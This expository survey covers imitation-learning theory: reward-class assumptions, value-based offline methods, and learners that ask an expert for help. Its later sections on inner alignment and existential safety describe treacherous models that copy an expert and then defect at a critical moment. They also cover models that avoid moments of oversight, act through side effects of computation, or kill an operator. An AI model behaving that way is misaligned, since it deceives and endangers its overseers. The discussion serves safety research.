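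Practice also takes time. The simulated robots in these last tests trained for a million steps. For a car making ten decisions a second, that would be about 28 hours of driving while still learning to drive. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* raises the same concern about settings where expert time is costly and failures are intolerable. It suggests using existing data to estimate how well the demonstrations cover the situations that matter, since cloning is enough when coverage is good, but leaves the estimation method to future work.

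A learner could also limit the damage by stopping. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies a learner that uses a set of other policies to decide when to end an episode early under changed dynamics. Its guarantee extends to experts outside the policy class and weakens gradually as the best policy in the class disagrees more with the expert. Stopping early protects a warehouse robot that can halt safely, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway also needs a safe way to stop.

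## Assuming a class of goals instead of a class of policies

When the expert is outside the policy class Π, the usual remedy is to look for the best policy within Π. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, drop Π. They assume nothing about how the expert behaves, only that the learner knows a manageable set of candidate definitions of a good outcome.

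Their example is answering questions. A maths problem can have millions of acceptable written solutions, which differ in method, wording and punctuation. A student's choice among them depends on habits that nobody could model, but the marking scheme may be short. The learner only has to write an acceptable solution, which need not match the student's.

The model has a single step. The expert receives a question x and gives an answer y, which a reward function r*(x, y) scores between 0 and 1. The whole answer counts as one action, however long it is. The learner sees n questions with the expert's answers but never the scores.

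| | Policy-class assumption | Reward-class assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | A class Π of policies | A class R of reward functions |
| Must belong to the class | The expert's policy | The true reward function |
| Can be anything | The reward function | The expert's policy |

### Which assumption asks for less?

Suppose the expert is optimal, so that every answer it might give is among the best under r*. A learner with a policy class Π can then build a reward class no larger than Π. For each policy in Π, it defines an artificial reward of 1 for any answer the policy sometimes gives and 0 for any other. If the learner earns at least 1 − ε under the expert's artificial reward, then at most a fraction ε of its answers are ones the expert would never give. The rest are among the best under r*, so the learner loses at most ε of the true reward. Any method that works for small reward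 classes therefore works for small policy classes.

The step from "the expert might have given this answer" to "this answer is best" relies on the expert being optimal. If the expert gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time and a wrong one 10 per cent of the time, the artificial reward is 1 for both, so a learner that always gives the wrong answer receives the maximum artificial reward.

The reverse construction produces an enormous policy class. Suppose the only possible marking scheme allows ten answers to each of 1,000 questions. The learner needs no demonstrations, because log |R| is zero. But an optimal expert could favour any of the ten answers to each question, which makes 10^1000 deterministic policies and a log |Π| of about 2,300, without counting experts who vary their answers. This is why Joshi and colleagues call the reward-class assumption strictly weaker when the expert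 is optimal.

### How maximum likelihood fails

To use maximum likelihood, the learner has to turn R into a policy class, for example the class of all policies that give only correct answers under some reward function in R. Joshi and colleagues use two marking schemes for yes-or-no questions to show how this can fail. Under the strict scheme only "no" is correct, and under the lenient scheme both answers are. The strict scheme is the true one, so the expert always answers "no".

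One policy answers "no" to every question in the record and "yes" to all others. It belongs to the class because it is correct under the lenient scheme. It also gives the record a probability of 1, the highest possible, so maximum likelihood can select this policy, though it doesn't have to. If most new questions are missing from the record, the policy is wrong most of the time.

A smaller class has one policy for each scheme, which chooses evenly among the answers that the scheme allows. That would solve the yes-or-no problem, because the lenient policy gives each recorded "no" a probability of only one half. But the class leaves out experts who prefer some allowed answers to others. For example, suppose there is one question, to which the expert always answers y. Scheme 1 allows y and 99 other answers, while scheme 2, the true one, allows y and 100 answers that scheme 1 does not. Policy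 1 gives each demonstration a probability of 1/100 and policy 2 gives it 1/101, so maximum likelihood picks policy 1. After 1,000 demonstrations, the likelihood of policy 1 is about 21,000 times that of policy 2. Yet policy 1 is right only 1 per cent of the time, because y is the only one of its 100 answers that scheme 2 allows.

Each of these failures disappears if the learner uses the other policy class. In the one-question example, a learner using the larger class would repeat y. But if the same two schemes apply to a huge number of questions, most of them missing from the record, the learner can fail with either class.

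### Voting among candidate goals

The algorithm of Joshi and colleagues keeps a weight for every reward function in R, starting at 1. In the simplest case, answers are either right or wrong and the expert is always right. The learner then goes through the record once and does the following for each question:

1. It adds up, for every possible answer, the weights of the reward functions under which that answer is correct, and picks the answer with the highest total.
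2. It looks at the expert's answer and sets to zero the weight of every reward function under which that answer is wrong.
3. It doubles the weight of every remaining reward function under which its own answer is wrong.

The third step is surprising, because the learner doesn't know whether its own answer was wrong. An example shows why the step helps. Suppose there are five marking schemes, A to E, and E is the true one. Each question has two possible answers, p and q. On every question, p is correct under every scheme except E. Answer q is correct under all schemes but one: A on the first question, B on the second, C on the third and D on the fourth. The expert always answers q, and the learner breaks ties in favour of p.

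| Question | Weights of A, B, C, D, E | Total for p | Total for q | Learner's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | p (wrong) |
| 2 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 3 | 4 | q |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 | 2 | 3 | q |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | q |

The learner makes one mistake. Without the doubling, every vote would be a tie and the learner would be wrong all four times. In general, voting without doubling can lead to |R| − 1 mistakes, which is almost a million for a class of a million reward functions. Doubling limits the number of mistakes to log₂|R|, or 19 for the same class.

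The proof bounds the total weight of the reward functions. Functions under which only the expert's answer is right double in weight, and those under which only the learner's answer is right lose all their weight. The second group weighs at least as much as the first before the update, because the learner's answer won the vote, so the total never rises above its starting value of |R|. The true reward function never loses weight and doubles with each mistake, so after M mistakes it weighs 2^M, which cannot exceed |R|.

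For rewards between 0 and 1, the algorithm uses gentler updates. It multiplies each weight by

(1 + γ)^a (1 − γ)^b,

where γ is a step size, and a and b are the amounts by which the learner's answer and the expert's answer fall short of the best possible score under that reward function. To answer a new question, the learner picks a random moment in its training and uses the weights it had then. If the expert is optimal, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner's expected loss is at most

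(16 log₂|R| + 12 log₂(2/δ)) / n.

For a class that takes 1,000 bits to specify, with 100,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, this is about 0.16. It does not depend on the number of possible answers or the number of correct ones.

Computation is the main obstacle, since a 1,000-bit class needs about 10^301 weights. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) extends the method to reward functions with continuous parameters by holding one vote over candidates at many levels of precision. For linear rewards with d parameters, the total loss stays on the order of d no matter how many questions arrive. But the vote still takes a lot of computation in general, and the paper gives a fast exact version only when a single parameter varies.

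### When the expert makes mistakes

Let Δ be the amount by which the expert's expected reward falls short of the best possible. The bound of Joshi and colleagues then has the order

√(Δ log|R| / n) + log|R| / n.

Because of the square root, a suboptimal expert can require far more demonstrations. With the 1,000-bit class and the theorem's constants, bringing the loss relative to the expert down to 0.01 takes about 1.6 million demonstrations if the expert is optimal and nearly 200 million if it falls short by 0.1.

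Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, prove that some slowdown of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose one of two answers is correct and the expert gives it 52 per cent of the time. To do nearly as well, the learner has to find out which answer the expert prefers, and the number of demonstrations needed grows with the inverse square of the strength of that preference. If the learner may submit two answers and only the better one counts, as when a test suite checks two versions of a program, it can submit both without knowing which is better. They show that, with two or more answers, the number of demonstrations grows only as 1/ε for a target error ε, however bad the expert is.

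### The driver that outdid its teacher

The idea predates its use for answering questions. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng assumed that the unknown reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and collisions. Their algorithm matches the expert's average for each feature, so the learner's performance is close to the expert's, whether that is good or bad.

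*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) uses the same kind of reward class and treats learning as a game against the reward function, much as inverse reinforcement learning does. In each round, the learner finds the best policy for the current feature weights, and the algorithm then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy does worst relative to the expert. The final policy is a random choice among the policies from all rounds. Joshi and colleagues credit this as an earlier version of their method. The 2007 algorithm covers tasks with many steps and random transitions, but the learner has to know or estimate the transition probabilities. Joshi and colleagues' algorithm needs only one pass through the data and fewer demonstrations when the expert is optimal.

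Syed and Schapire tested their method in a driving game with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove slowly and tried to hit things, averaging 2.23 collisions a second. The older method reproduced this behavior exactly. Their method drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road.

The improvement came from the reward class rather than the demonstrations. When Syed and Schapire ran the algorithm with no expert, it again drove at medium speed without collisions. The class allowed only positive weights on the three features, which already implied that collisions are bad. They note that if the class also includes the opposite of every feature, the learner goes back to mimicking the expert. A faster expert did help, as the learner kept that expert's high speed and cut collisions from 1.1 to 0.5 a second.

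### Assuming structure in the environment's values

Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, also leave the expert's policy unrestricted, and they allow many steps with unknown transitions. They assume instead that the learner knows a class of functions that contains the value function Q^π of every policy π. Q^π(s, a) is the expected total reward for taking action a in state s and then following π. In the simplest version, each Q^π is a weighted sum of d known features of the state and action.

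The method rests on an old identity, which in the notation used so far is

J(π*) − J(π) = E[ Σ_t ( Q^π(s_t, a_t) − Q^π(s_t, π) ) ],

where the states s_t and actions a_t come from the expert's episodes and Q^π(s_t, π) is the average value of the actions that π would take in s_t. The right-hand side needs only the expert's record and the function Q^π. The learner doesn't know Q^π, but it knows a class that contains it, so it can guard against the worst case.

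The algorithm, SPOIL (Saddle-Point Offline Imitation Learning), starts from a policy that gives every action equal probability and repeats two steps. It first finds the function Q in the class that scores the expert's recorded actions highest relative to the current policy's. It then multiplies the policy's probability of each action a in state s by exp(ηQ(s, a)), where η is a step size, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. It returns the policy from a randomly chosen round.

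This works offline, although Viano and colleagues later proved that offline methods that choose actions by their values can fail. These results are consistent because the counterexample applies when the class is only known to contain the expert's value function, while SPOIL needs a class that contains the value function of every policy, including the poor ones the learner tries.

In the linear case, reaching an error of ε in average reward per step takes on the order of d/((1 − γ)²ε²) recorded state-action pairs, up to logarithms, where γ is the discount factor for later rewards and 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon. With seven features (d = 7), an effective horizon of 100 and an error of 0.1, that is about 7 million pairs. For general function classes, the order is 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε⁴) times the logarithms of the number of actions and the size of the class. The first factor alone is a trillion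 in the same example. The number of actions matters when each action is a written answer, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 words or word-parts, the logarithm of the number of possible 1,000-unit texts is almost 11,000.

Moulin and colleagues tested SPOIL on a random environment with 500 states, 1,000 actions and seven features. They used two experts, one with a simple seven-parameter policy and the other a three-layer neural network trained to behave like the first. SPOIL did well with both experts, but behaviour cloning did much worse with the network, even though its policy class contained that expert. Since the two experts were meant to behave alike, the experiment mainly shows that cloning does worse when it has to search a large policy class. Moulin and colleagues point out that they made the environment much simpler than the policy class, that the environment is often the more complex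 of the two, and that cloning should do better than SPOIL in those cases. On three standard control tasks, SPOIL did better than cloning and about as well as IQ-Learn, an established method that also learns value functions.

### Has the burden only moved?

A reward class, like a policy class, must be small, be known in advance and include the correct function. So assuming a reward class instead helps only where people can describe success more easily than behaviour. This is plausible for a program that has to pass certain tests, but less so for a surgeon, whose standards may be as hard to write down as their technique.

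A class of rewards is not necessarily smaller than a class of policies. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines a related question for language models trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. It proves that if the two classes are equivalent, learning a reward and then optimising it perfectly gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly. Developers often build the reward model and the policy from the same network, yet learning the reward first tends to work better in practice. The explanation that held up best in the paper's tests is that when checking an answer is easier than producing one, the reward is often simpler than the policy and so easier to learn.

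A reward class can also be easy to learn from complete information and impossible to learn from demonstrations. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three answers and infinitely many marking schemes. Under all but one of the schemes, answer 1 is always correct, along with either 2 or 3 depending on the question. Under the exceptional scheme, 2 and 3 are always correct and 1 never is. Seeing all the correct answers to a single question would settle which case applies, but demonstrations from an expert who never gives answer 1 are consistent with both. Answer 1 is wrong under the exceptional scheme, and on a new question either 2 or 3 may be wrong under the other schemes. The bound of Joshi and colleagues does not apply because the class is infinite.

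If the reward class doesn't contain the true reward, the harm depends on how the class differs from it. Syed and Schapire show that when some reward in the class is within ε of the true one in every state, the loss grows by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). It is more dangerous for every reward in the class to omit something the true reward depends on. Suppose every marking scheme in the class checks only the final number, while the real examiner also wants the working. The expert always shows the working, but the learner can satisfy every scheme with the number alone. Behaviour cloning would have copied the working without being told that it matters.

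The change also keeps the assumption of full observability. Moulin and colleagues mention unseen influences as one reason human behaviour may not fit a simple policy class, but their identity still holds only if the expert acts on the recorded history. The doctor's record, for example, does not show which of the two drugs cures everybody.

### When to match the reward and when to match the expert

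Matching an expert's behaviour can be impossible even when matching the expert's reward is trivial. If every answer to every question is correct, the learner needs no data to earn full reward, but it cannot tell from any finite record which answer the expert would give to a new question. For proofs, programs and other work that someone can check, the expert's style is a distraction, and reward is the right aim. Aiming for reward also lets the learner do better than a poor expert, which aiming to match behaviour does not.

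If a learner matches the expert's behaviour closely enough that their episodes have nearly the same distribution, its loss is small under every bounded reward computed from the record, including rewards that nobody thought of. A guarantee based on a reward class covers only rewards in or near that class. Cloning is therefore the safer choice when the expert is good, the policy class is adequate and nobody can list what makes the behaviour good.

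In some tasks, the goal is to reproduce the distribution of behaviour. A simulator for testing self-driving cars needs simulated drivers who hesitate, speed and misjudge gaps about as often as real ones do. Joshi and colleagues argue that a question-answering system rarely needs this, and that where people disagree it should describe the disagreement instead of picking an answer at random. That advice is reasonable for question answering, but it doesn't apply to a simulated driver, which has to either pull out or wait.

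## Very broad classes and learners that ask for help

A learner that has to act as the expert would, like a simulated driver at a junction, again needs a policy class. If nobody can write down a small class that contains the expert, one option is to use a class so broad that the expert is almost certainly in it. The natural candidate is the set of all computer programs that compute a policy, which is infinite but countable, so a single list can include every program.

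The earlier guarantee depends on log |Π|, so it gives no bound for an infinite class. We can extend it by giving every policy π a prior weight w(π), with the weights adding up to 1. For programs, the weight can halve with every extra bit of length. If the learner picks the policy with the highest value of w(π)² times the probability of the record, the earlier proof still works, with 1/w(π*) in place of |Π|. If the expert's program takes 1,000 bits, the log term is 693, the same as for a class of 2^1000 policies. For recorded episodes, a very broad class therefore requires little extra data, although nobody can search through all programs.

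### One endless episode

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) uses such a class for a harder task. The guarantees for learning from recorded demonstrations assume many separate episodes, so a learner that ruins one can start again in the next. The learner in this paper has a single endless episode, like a self-driving system with only one car or a sales representative who cannot restart a relationship with a client.

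At every step, the learner either acts or asks the expert, who then chooses the action. The environment can follow any rule, even one that depends on the whole past, and the expert may act partly at random. The only assumption about the expert's policy is that it belongs to the known countable class. Each policy in the class serves as a model of the expert, and the learner goes through three stages at each step:

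1. It updates the weight of every model. The new weight is proportional to w(π) ∏ π(a_k | h_k), where the product runs only over the steps k at which the expert chose the action a_k after history h_k.
2. It ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it, where α is a small number set in advance. At most 1/α models remain.
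3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining model assigns to it, and asks the expert with the probability left over.

The first stage ignores the learner's own actions, so the learner cannot mistake them for the expert's, as the clone in the bandit did.

Suppose two models remain and there are two actions. One model gives the actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the other gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The learner takes the first action with probability 0.4, takes the second with probability 0.3, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.3. If the first model is correct, the second action happens with probability 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.39, compared with 0.3 if the expert always acted.

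If θ is the probability that the learner asks for help, and the true model is among the remaining models, no action is more than 1 + θ times as probable as it is under the expert. An action that the expert would never take therefore has zero probability. If the learner averaged the models instead, one bad model could give such an action some probability.

Cohen and colleagues tested the algorithm on an invented travel agency that recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, and the expert says yes to each with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. That makes 3^12, or 531,441, possible experts. A client quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching their taste. The test had 20 runs of 32,768 steps, and about three-eighths of the steps brought a request. No client quit in any run, and the learner asked the expert an average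 of 487 times per run, handling about 96 per cent of the requests alone.

### The price of breadth

The theorems promise much less than this. Let θ_t be the probability of asking at step t, A the number of actions and w the prior weight of the true model. The first theorem bounds the expected sum of the cubes of θ_t over the whole endless run:

E[ Σ_t θ_t³ ] ≤ A (24/w + 12) / α³.

Because the sum is finite, the learner asks for help less and less often, though it may never stop. The second theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − α/w, that the learner always keeps the true model. For that probability to be high, α must be well below w, and the first bound then grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴ as w shrinks.

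For a small class of 1,000 equally weighted models with two actions, setting α to 0.00001 retains the true model with probability 99 per cent and gives a bound on the sum of 4.8 × 10^19. The learner could ask at every step for that many steps without exceeding the bound, which would take about 150 billion years at ten decisions a second. For an expert with a 1,000-bit program, 1/w⁴ is about 10^1204, whereas the guarantee for recorded episodes depends only on log(1/w), which is 693.

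For the travel agency, where α was 10^(−14), the same bound is about 10^50. The proof is probably loose, but Cohen and colleagues do not know whether a better bound is possible. They suggest letting the expert act alone at first. If half of the remaining weight belongs to models that confidently predict the wrong action, a single step nearly doubles the weight of the true model. The learner can then use the true model's weight at the end of this period as the new w.

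Another theorem covers events such as a crash. Suppose the event has probability p over t steps when the expert always acts. Let P be the probability that it happens when the learner is running and the true model never drops out. If s is the right-hand side of the first bound, the proof shows that

P ≤ p · exp( (t²s/P)^(1/3) ).

If p is zero, P is zero too, but the bound is very weak for events that are merely rare. In the example with 1,000 models and a run of 1,000 steps, it rules out P = 1 only if p is below 10^(−158,000,000). For such a short run, a better bound is P ≤ 2^1000 p, because each step at most doubles the probability. The guarantee is therefore useful for things the expert would never do, but it provides almost no assurance about car crashes, because even good drivers sometimes have them.

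The algorithm also doesn't guarantee that whole runs stay close to the expert's. The bound on the KL divergence between the two distributions grows as t^(2/3), so the average divergence per step goes to zero, but the total may keep growing.

### What remains of full observability

Cohen and colleagues treat the whole history as the state, so they need no Markov condition, and much of the world may stay hidden. But every model in the class is a function of the history that the learner and the expert share. The bounds on events and on divergence also require a "fair" environment, where an action has the same consequences whether the expert or the learner chose it.

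An expert with private information breaks this condition. If the button game is repeated with a new coin every ten presses, the expert's first press in each game is red half the time, and no model can predict it from the shared history better than chance. Once the models agree on those odds, the learner hardly ever asks for help and guesses instead. About half of its games then start with a wrong press, which the expert would never make. A broader class would not help, because this one already contains every program that reads the history.

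### A crowd of bad models

A class that contains every program also contains dangerous ones. Some might predict the expert perfectly until a critical moment and then predict a harmful action, because they contain a planner with its own goal. AI safety researchers use the term "inner alignment" for the problem of preventing this. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, presents the algorithm as a theoretical solution, and other researchers examined the claim in the comments.

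Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a case with N models, one of which is right, and N dangerous decisions. On one unknown decision, all the bad models predict the same disastrous action. On each of the others, a single bad model disagrees with the rest. The learner cannot tell which decision is the disastrous one, so it has to ask every time, and most questions eliminate only one model. The number of questions therefore grows as 1/w. Christiano guessed that w is below 2^(−10^14) for a realistic model of a person, which would make the number of questions impractically large.

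Cohen accepted the reasoning but thought the case unrealistic. Cohen expected most wrong models to fail early and in large groups, so that the learner would need only about log(1/w) questions to remove them. Many of the surviving treacherous models would, on this view, choose the same especially valuable moment to defect, and one question would then eliminate them together. Christiano answered that a competent treacherous model would avoid any moment when the learner was likely to ask for help.

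Much then depends on the prior weight of the treacherous models relative to the true one. If the true model takes 100 bits more to specify than a treacherous one, the treacherous one has about 2^100 times its prior weight. Cohen expected the true model to be shorter, because a treacherous program has to compute the expert's action and also determine when to depart from it. But as Christiano pointed out in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a program can be shorter than its subroutine if it generates that subroutine by running something simpler.

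Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched an algorithm for two actions and deterministic models in which the number of requests for help depends on this ratio. It assumes that the true model has a prior weight of at least δ and that all malign models together have a weight of at most ε. The learner discards every model with a weight below δ. At each step, it adds up the weights of the remaining models that predict each action. It acts if one action's total exceeds the other's by more than ε or if all remaining models predict the same action, and otherwise it asks for help. A difference of more than ε means that the harmless models alone would have led to the same choice.

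The number of questions is of order

log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

At first, each question removes about half the remaining weight. Once only about ε is left, each question removes at least one model of weight δ or more. If ε is 0.001 and δ is one in a million, the learner asks about 1,000 questions, compared with a million in Christiano's case. Christiano agreed that this settles the number of questions for deterministic experts, and expected something like (ε/δ)² questions for experts who act partly at random. But Christiano thought there was a significant probability that ε/δ is 2^100 or more, in which case the improvement would not be enough.

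Kosoy had already used asking for help when models disagree, in a learner meant to outperform its expert. Cohen asked what would happen if the expert fell into some trap once in a billion times. Kosoy confirmed that the original analysis then gives no bound on how often the learner falls into it, because the analysis assumes that the expert never takes an unsafe action, and added that the result extends to experts whose unsafe actions are much rarer than their optimal ones. To outperform its expert, a learner must sometimes prefer an action that the expert takes only occasionally, so it needs some assurance that such actions are safe. Cohen's learner doesn't need this assurance, but it only matches the expert.

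Koen Holtman, another commenter, gave an example in which the operator's survival depends on α. Suppose ten billion equally weighted models behave identically until the operator is distracted, and then all but the true one predict an action that kills the operator. If α is 1/10,000, the learner keeps 10,000 models, and the true one has a one-in-a-million chance of being among them. The models it keeps almost certainly agree, so the learner acts without asking and kills the operator. After that, nobody answers its questions, and it gradually concludes that the expert's policy is to do nothing. If α is below one in ten billion, the learner keeps every model and asks in time. So the right α depends on w, and Cohen and colleagues have no general advice on how to estimate w.

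### Modelling a world that contains the computer

Realizability looks especially doubtful for a computer that has to model a world that contains it, since it has no room for a complete copy of itself and everything else. Cohen's post gives two replies. First, an imitator only needs to model the expert, and the computer can be bigger than the expert. Second, a learner that had to model the whole world could model everything outside the computer, conditional on the computer's walls not breaking. As long as the walls don't break, this model predicts as well as a model of the whole world.

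The first reply is plausible when the expert is a single person, but less so when the expert depends on the learner. In iterated amplification, a proposal for building stronger AI systems safely, the expert is a person helped by copies of an earlier learner, and each round produces a more capable expert to imitate. Kosoy noted in a comment that after enough rounds the expert is too complex to simulate exactly.

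The second reply depends on the computer affecting the world only through its output. Kosoy pointed out that a malign model might instead act through the physical side effects of its computation. The best remedy Kosoy knew of was homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. Cohen agreed that the algorithm does not cover this kind of attack.

Cohen and colleagues admit that realizability is unrealistic in many settings, because no computational model of a person will match the person exactly. Even a small mismatch can matter, because the learner may discard its safest model over one rare error, as in the foggy-drive example. If the remaining models agree on a bad action, the learner will not ask for help. It will also not ask if all the models share an error. Another commenter, Vlad Mikulik, raised this risk about approximations such as groups of neural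 networks. Cohen replied that the claim was only about idealised Bayesian reasoning.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

The learner can also decide when to ask by measuring how far a situation is from earlier ones. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that receives an input at each of T steps and either acts or asks the expert. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The learner never observes these probabilities. Their product is the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run, and the learner's regret is the expert's product minus its own.

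To reuse earlier answers, the learner relies on an assumption called local generalization. If the learner faces input x but takes the action the expert would take for input x′, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some constant L.

Plaut and colleagues prove that this is not enough. If the expert's policy can be anything, the worst-case regret of a learner that asks in a vanishing share of steps approaches 1. Their proof uses random inputs between 0 and 1 and divides that range into sections, each with its own safe action. Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and L is 1. The learner never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, and it picks the wrong action in about half of those. It therefore takes roughly 450,000 wrong actions, each with an average risk of 1/40,000. Its chance of surviving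 is about 1 in 77,000, although the expert is always safe.

A guarantee becomes possible if the expert's policy is a fixed rule that assigns one action to each input and the learner knows a suitable class of policies that contains it. The class may be infinite, but it must have either a finite Littlestone dimension or a finite VC dimension. A finite Littlestone dimension means that a learner can limit its mistakes even if an adversary chooses the inputs. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. If only the VC dimension is finite, the inputs must also never be too concentrated in one region.

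The algorithm keeps mistakes rare by giving more weight to policies that agree with the expert's answers, and at each step it draws one policy according to these weights. It asks the expert for help at random from time to time, and also whenever the drawn policy proposes an action that the expert has not recommended for any nearby input. This distance check keeps the loss from each mistake small.

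For inputs with n dimensions, the regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on the class and the inputs. For a million steps, these expressions give:

| Dimensions of the input | Questions | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 373,000 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 |
| 960 | 996,000 | 0.99 |

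The last row corresponds to ALVINN's camera image. With that input, the learner would ask for help at almost every step and still have no useful guarantee. Plaut and colleagues note that the input can be any numerical description of the situation, so a description with only a few numbers would help, if one exists that satisfies local generalization.

In this model, the learner and the expert face the same inputs, so a learner that has driven into a ditch only has to do as well as the expert would in the ditch. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, remove this weakness by comparing the learner's total reward with what the expert would have earned from the same starting state, in tasks where some errors are permanent and nobody resets the learner. The loss and the number of questions both grow more slowly than T, so their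 averages per step go to zero. Earlier guarantees of this kind, including one by Kosoy (2019), assumed a finite number of states, so the learner could eventually ask about every one.

Both papers assume that the learner observes the full input or state and that the expert's action depends on nothing else. In the example of the doctor's two drugs, this assumption fails because two patients with identical records can need different drugs. The distance between their inputs is zero, so the learner treats the second patient as familiar and doesn't ask for help, even though copying the earlier answer may be disastrous.

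### Would a good imitator of humans be safe?

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that an advanced learner trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. A learner that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore be easy to tell apart from any human. That would make it a very poor imitator, and an advanced learner will probably imitate well.

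David Krueger had argued the opposite in 2019, in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*. Human decisions come from planning, so a flexible learner that imitates them should learn something close to a planning process. But it is unlikely to learn exactly the right one. For example, a person may plan only a limited time ahead, while the learned process has no such limit. Krueger expects such a process to adopt dangerous intermediate goals.

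Cohen and Hutter reply that a learner has to fit all of its data. No human has ever tried to secure a goal by first taking over the world, so such behaviour is easy to distinguish from human behaviour. They add that a model that plans like a human in most contexts and without limits in a few would be needlessly complicated.

This reply works if the record contains situations where the two kinds of planner act differently. If no one in the record ever had a realistic chance of seizing control, models of a limited and an unlimited planner might predict the same actions, and the learner would have to choose between them using its prior. Krueger's case therefore does not require the expert to be outside the class. Cohen and Hutter need the class to contain a good model of humans and the learner to prefer it. A learner that asks for help only has to keep that model among its candidates, because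 the candidates would disagree at the critical moment and the learner would then ask.

Krueger also lists considerations that might weaken the case for danger. One is that developers could restrict the class to exclude planners. But people plan, so this would probably exclude the expert too. Another is that the human may know things the learner does not, in which case the learned solution may look very different. That possibility also weakens the case for safety, as the repeating rule in the button game shows. Still, most failures of this kind would be clumsy, and taking over the world would require great competence.

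Cohen and Hutter also consider a treacherous planner inside a neural network, which imitates humans during training so that it can act on its own goal later. During training, the planner would contribute only by approving the output of the part of the network that imitates humans. They expect training to replace the planner with something simpler that always approves. They are less confident in this argument than in their others because it depends on the network's architecture.

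Their conclusion does not extend to systems trained to pursue long-term goals. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, describe today's leading language models as reinforcement learners with a penalty for departing from the predictions of an imitator. They show that if the imitator is a Bayesian model of a trusted policy, the penalty does not reliably control the agent. They propose using the learner that asks for help as the imitator instead, but they have no practical way to compute its predictions, so any real system would have to approximate them.

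## Do large models and long memories make the assumptions harmless?

The case for keeping both assumptions has three premises. The first is that a large network can represent almost any expert, so the policy class will contain the expert. The second is that a network that reads a long history can infer almost anything the latest observation leaves out. The third is that plain cloning works in practice, despite its theoretical faults. If all three are true, anyone with enough data and computing power can rely on the standard guarantees and treat the failures as rare exceptions.

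### Cloning over longer episodes

Foster and colleagues tested whether cloning gets worse as episodes get longer. In each of their four tasks, a neural network played the expert, and the learner was a network of the same design, starting from random weights. They scaled the rewards so that the expert earned at most 1 on average at every episode length.

Two of the tasks were Walker2d, in which a simulated two-legged figure learns to walk, and the Atari game BeamRider. As the horizon rose from 50 to 500 steps, the learner's regret stayed about the same on Walker2d and fell slightly on BeamRider. One likely reason for the fall is that longer episodes contain more recorded decisions.

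Regret did grow in the other two tasks. The growth was slight in a simple driving game with lanes and obstacles. It was clearer in a text task, where a small language model had to close a string of brackets in the right order using exactly H symbols. (The paper's introduction calls performance on this task largely independent of the horizon, but its results section reports the increase.)

Foster and colleagues attribute the increase to the difficulty of the task, since closing a longer string of brackets takes a more complex policy. A rough measure of complexity, based on the size of the expert network's weights, grew strongly with H for the brackets and much less for the driving game. This fits their theorem, in which the horizon can have an effect through the policy class. But it weakens the first premise. The learner's network could represent the expert, because the two had the same design,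 yet it learned less from the same number of demonstrations as the expert became more complex.

They also prove that representing the expert can be far easier than learning from it. In their two-step example, the expert's first action follows a rule that takes about N bits to specify, while its second action is simple. An offline learner that must choose from the class needs on the order of N demonstrations to do well. DAgger needs only a few episodes, because it can learn to correct the result at the second step without learning the first rule.

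### Three levels of difficulty

All four tasks gave the learner the expert's inputs and architecture. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, call this the easy regime, where the expert belongs to the learner's policy class and more data can drive the error to zero. They found that the field's usual test tasks fall into this regime. With 25 demonstrations, cloning scored 5,349 on Walker2d, compared with the expert's 5,496, and 4,605 on HalfCheetah, compared with the expert's 4,487. On Ant it scored 3,353 to the expert's 4,186, though both scores varied widely. Spencer and colleagues repeated experiments in which earlier papers had reported poor results for cloning. With better optimisation and different networks, cloning did reasonably well.

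They call these benchmarks "realizable and simple". Good results on them show that cloning works when the assumptions hold, which nobody disputes. Walker2d is one of these benchmarks, so the flat curve that Foster and colleagues found there is weak evidence about harder tasks.

In the hard regime, the expert is outside the policy class and never visits some of the states the learner reaches. Loss can then grow with the square of the horizon, H², and in the worst case only further access to the expert prevents this.

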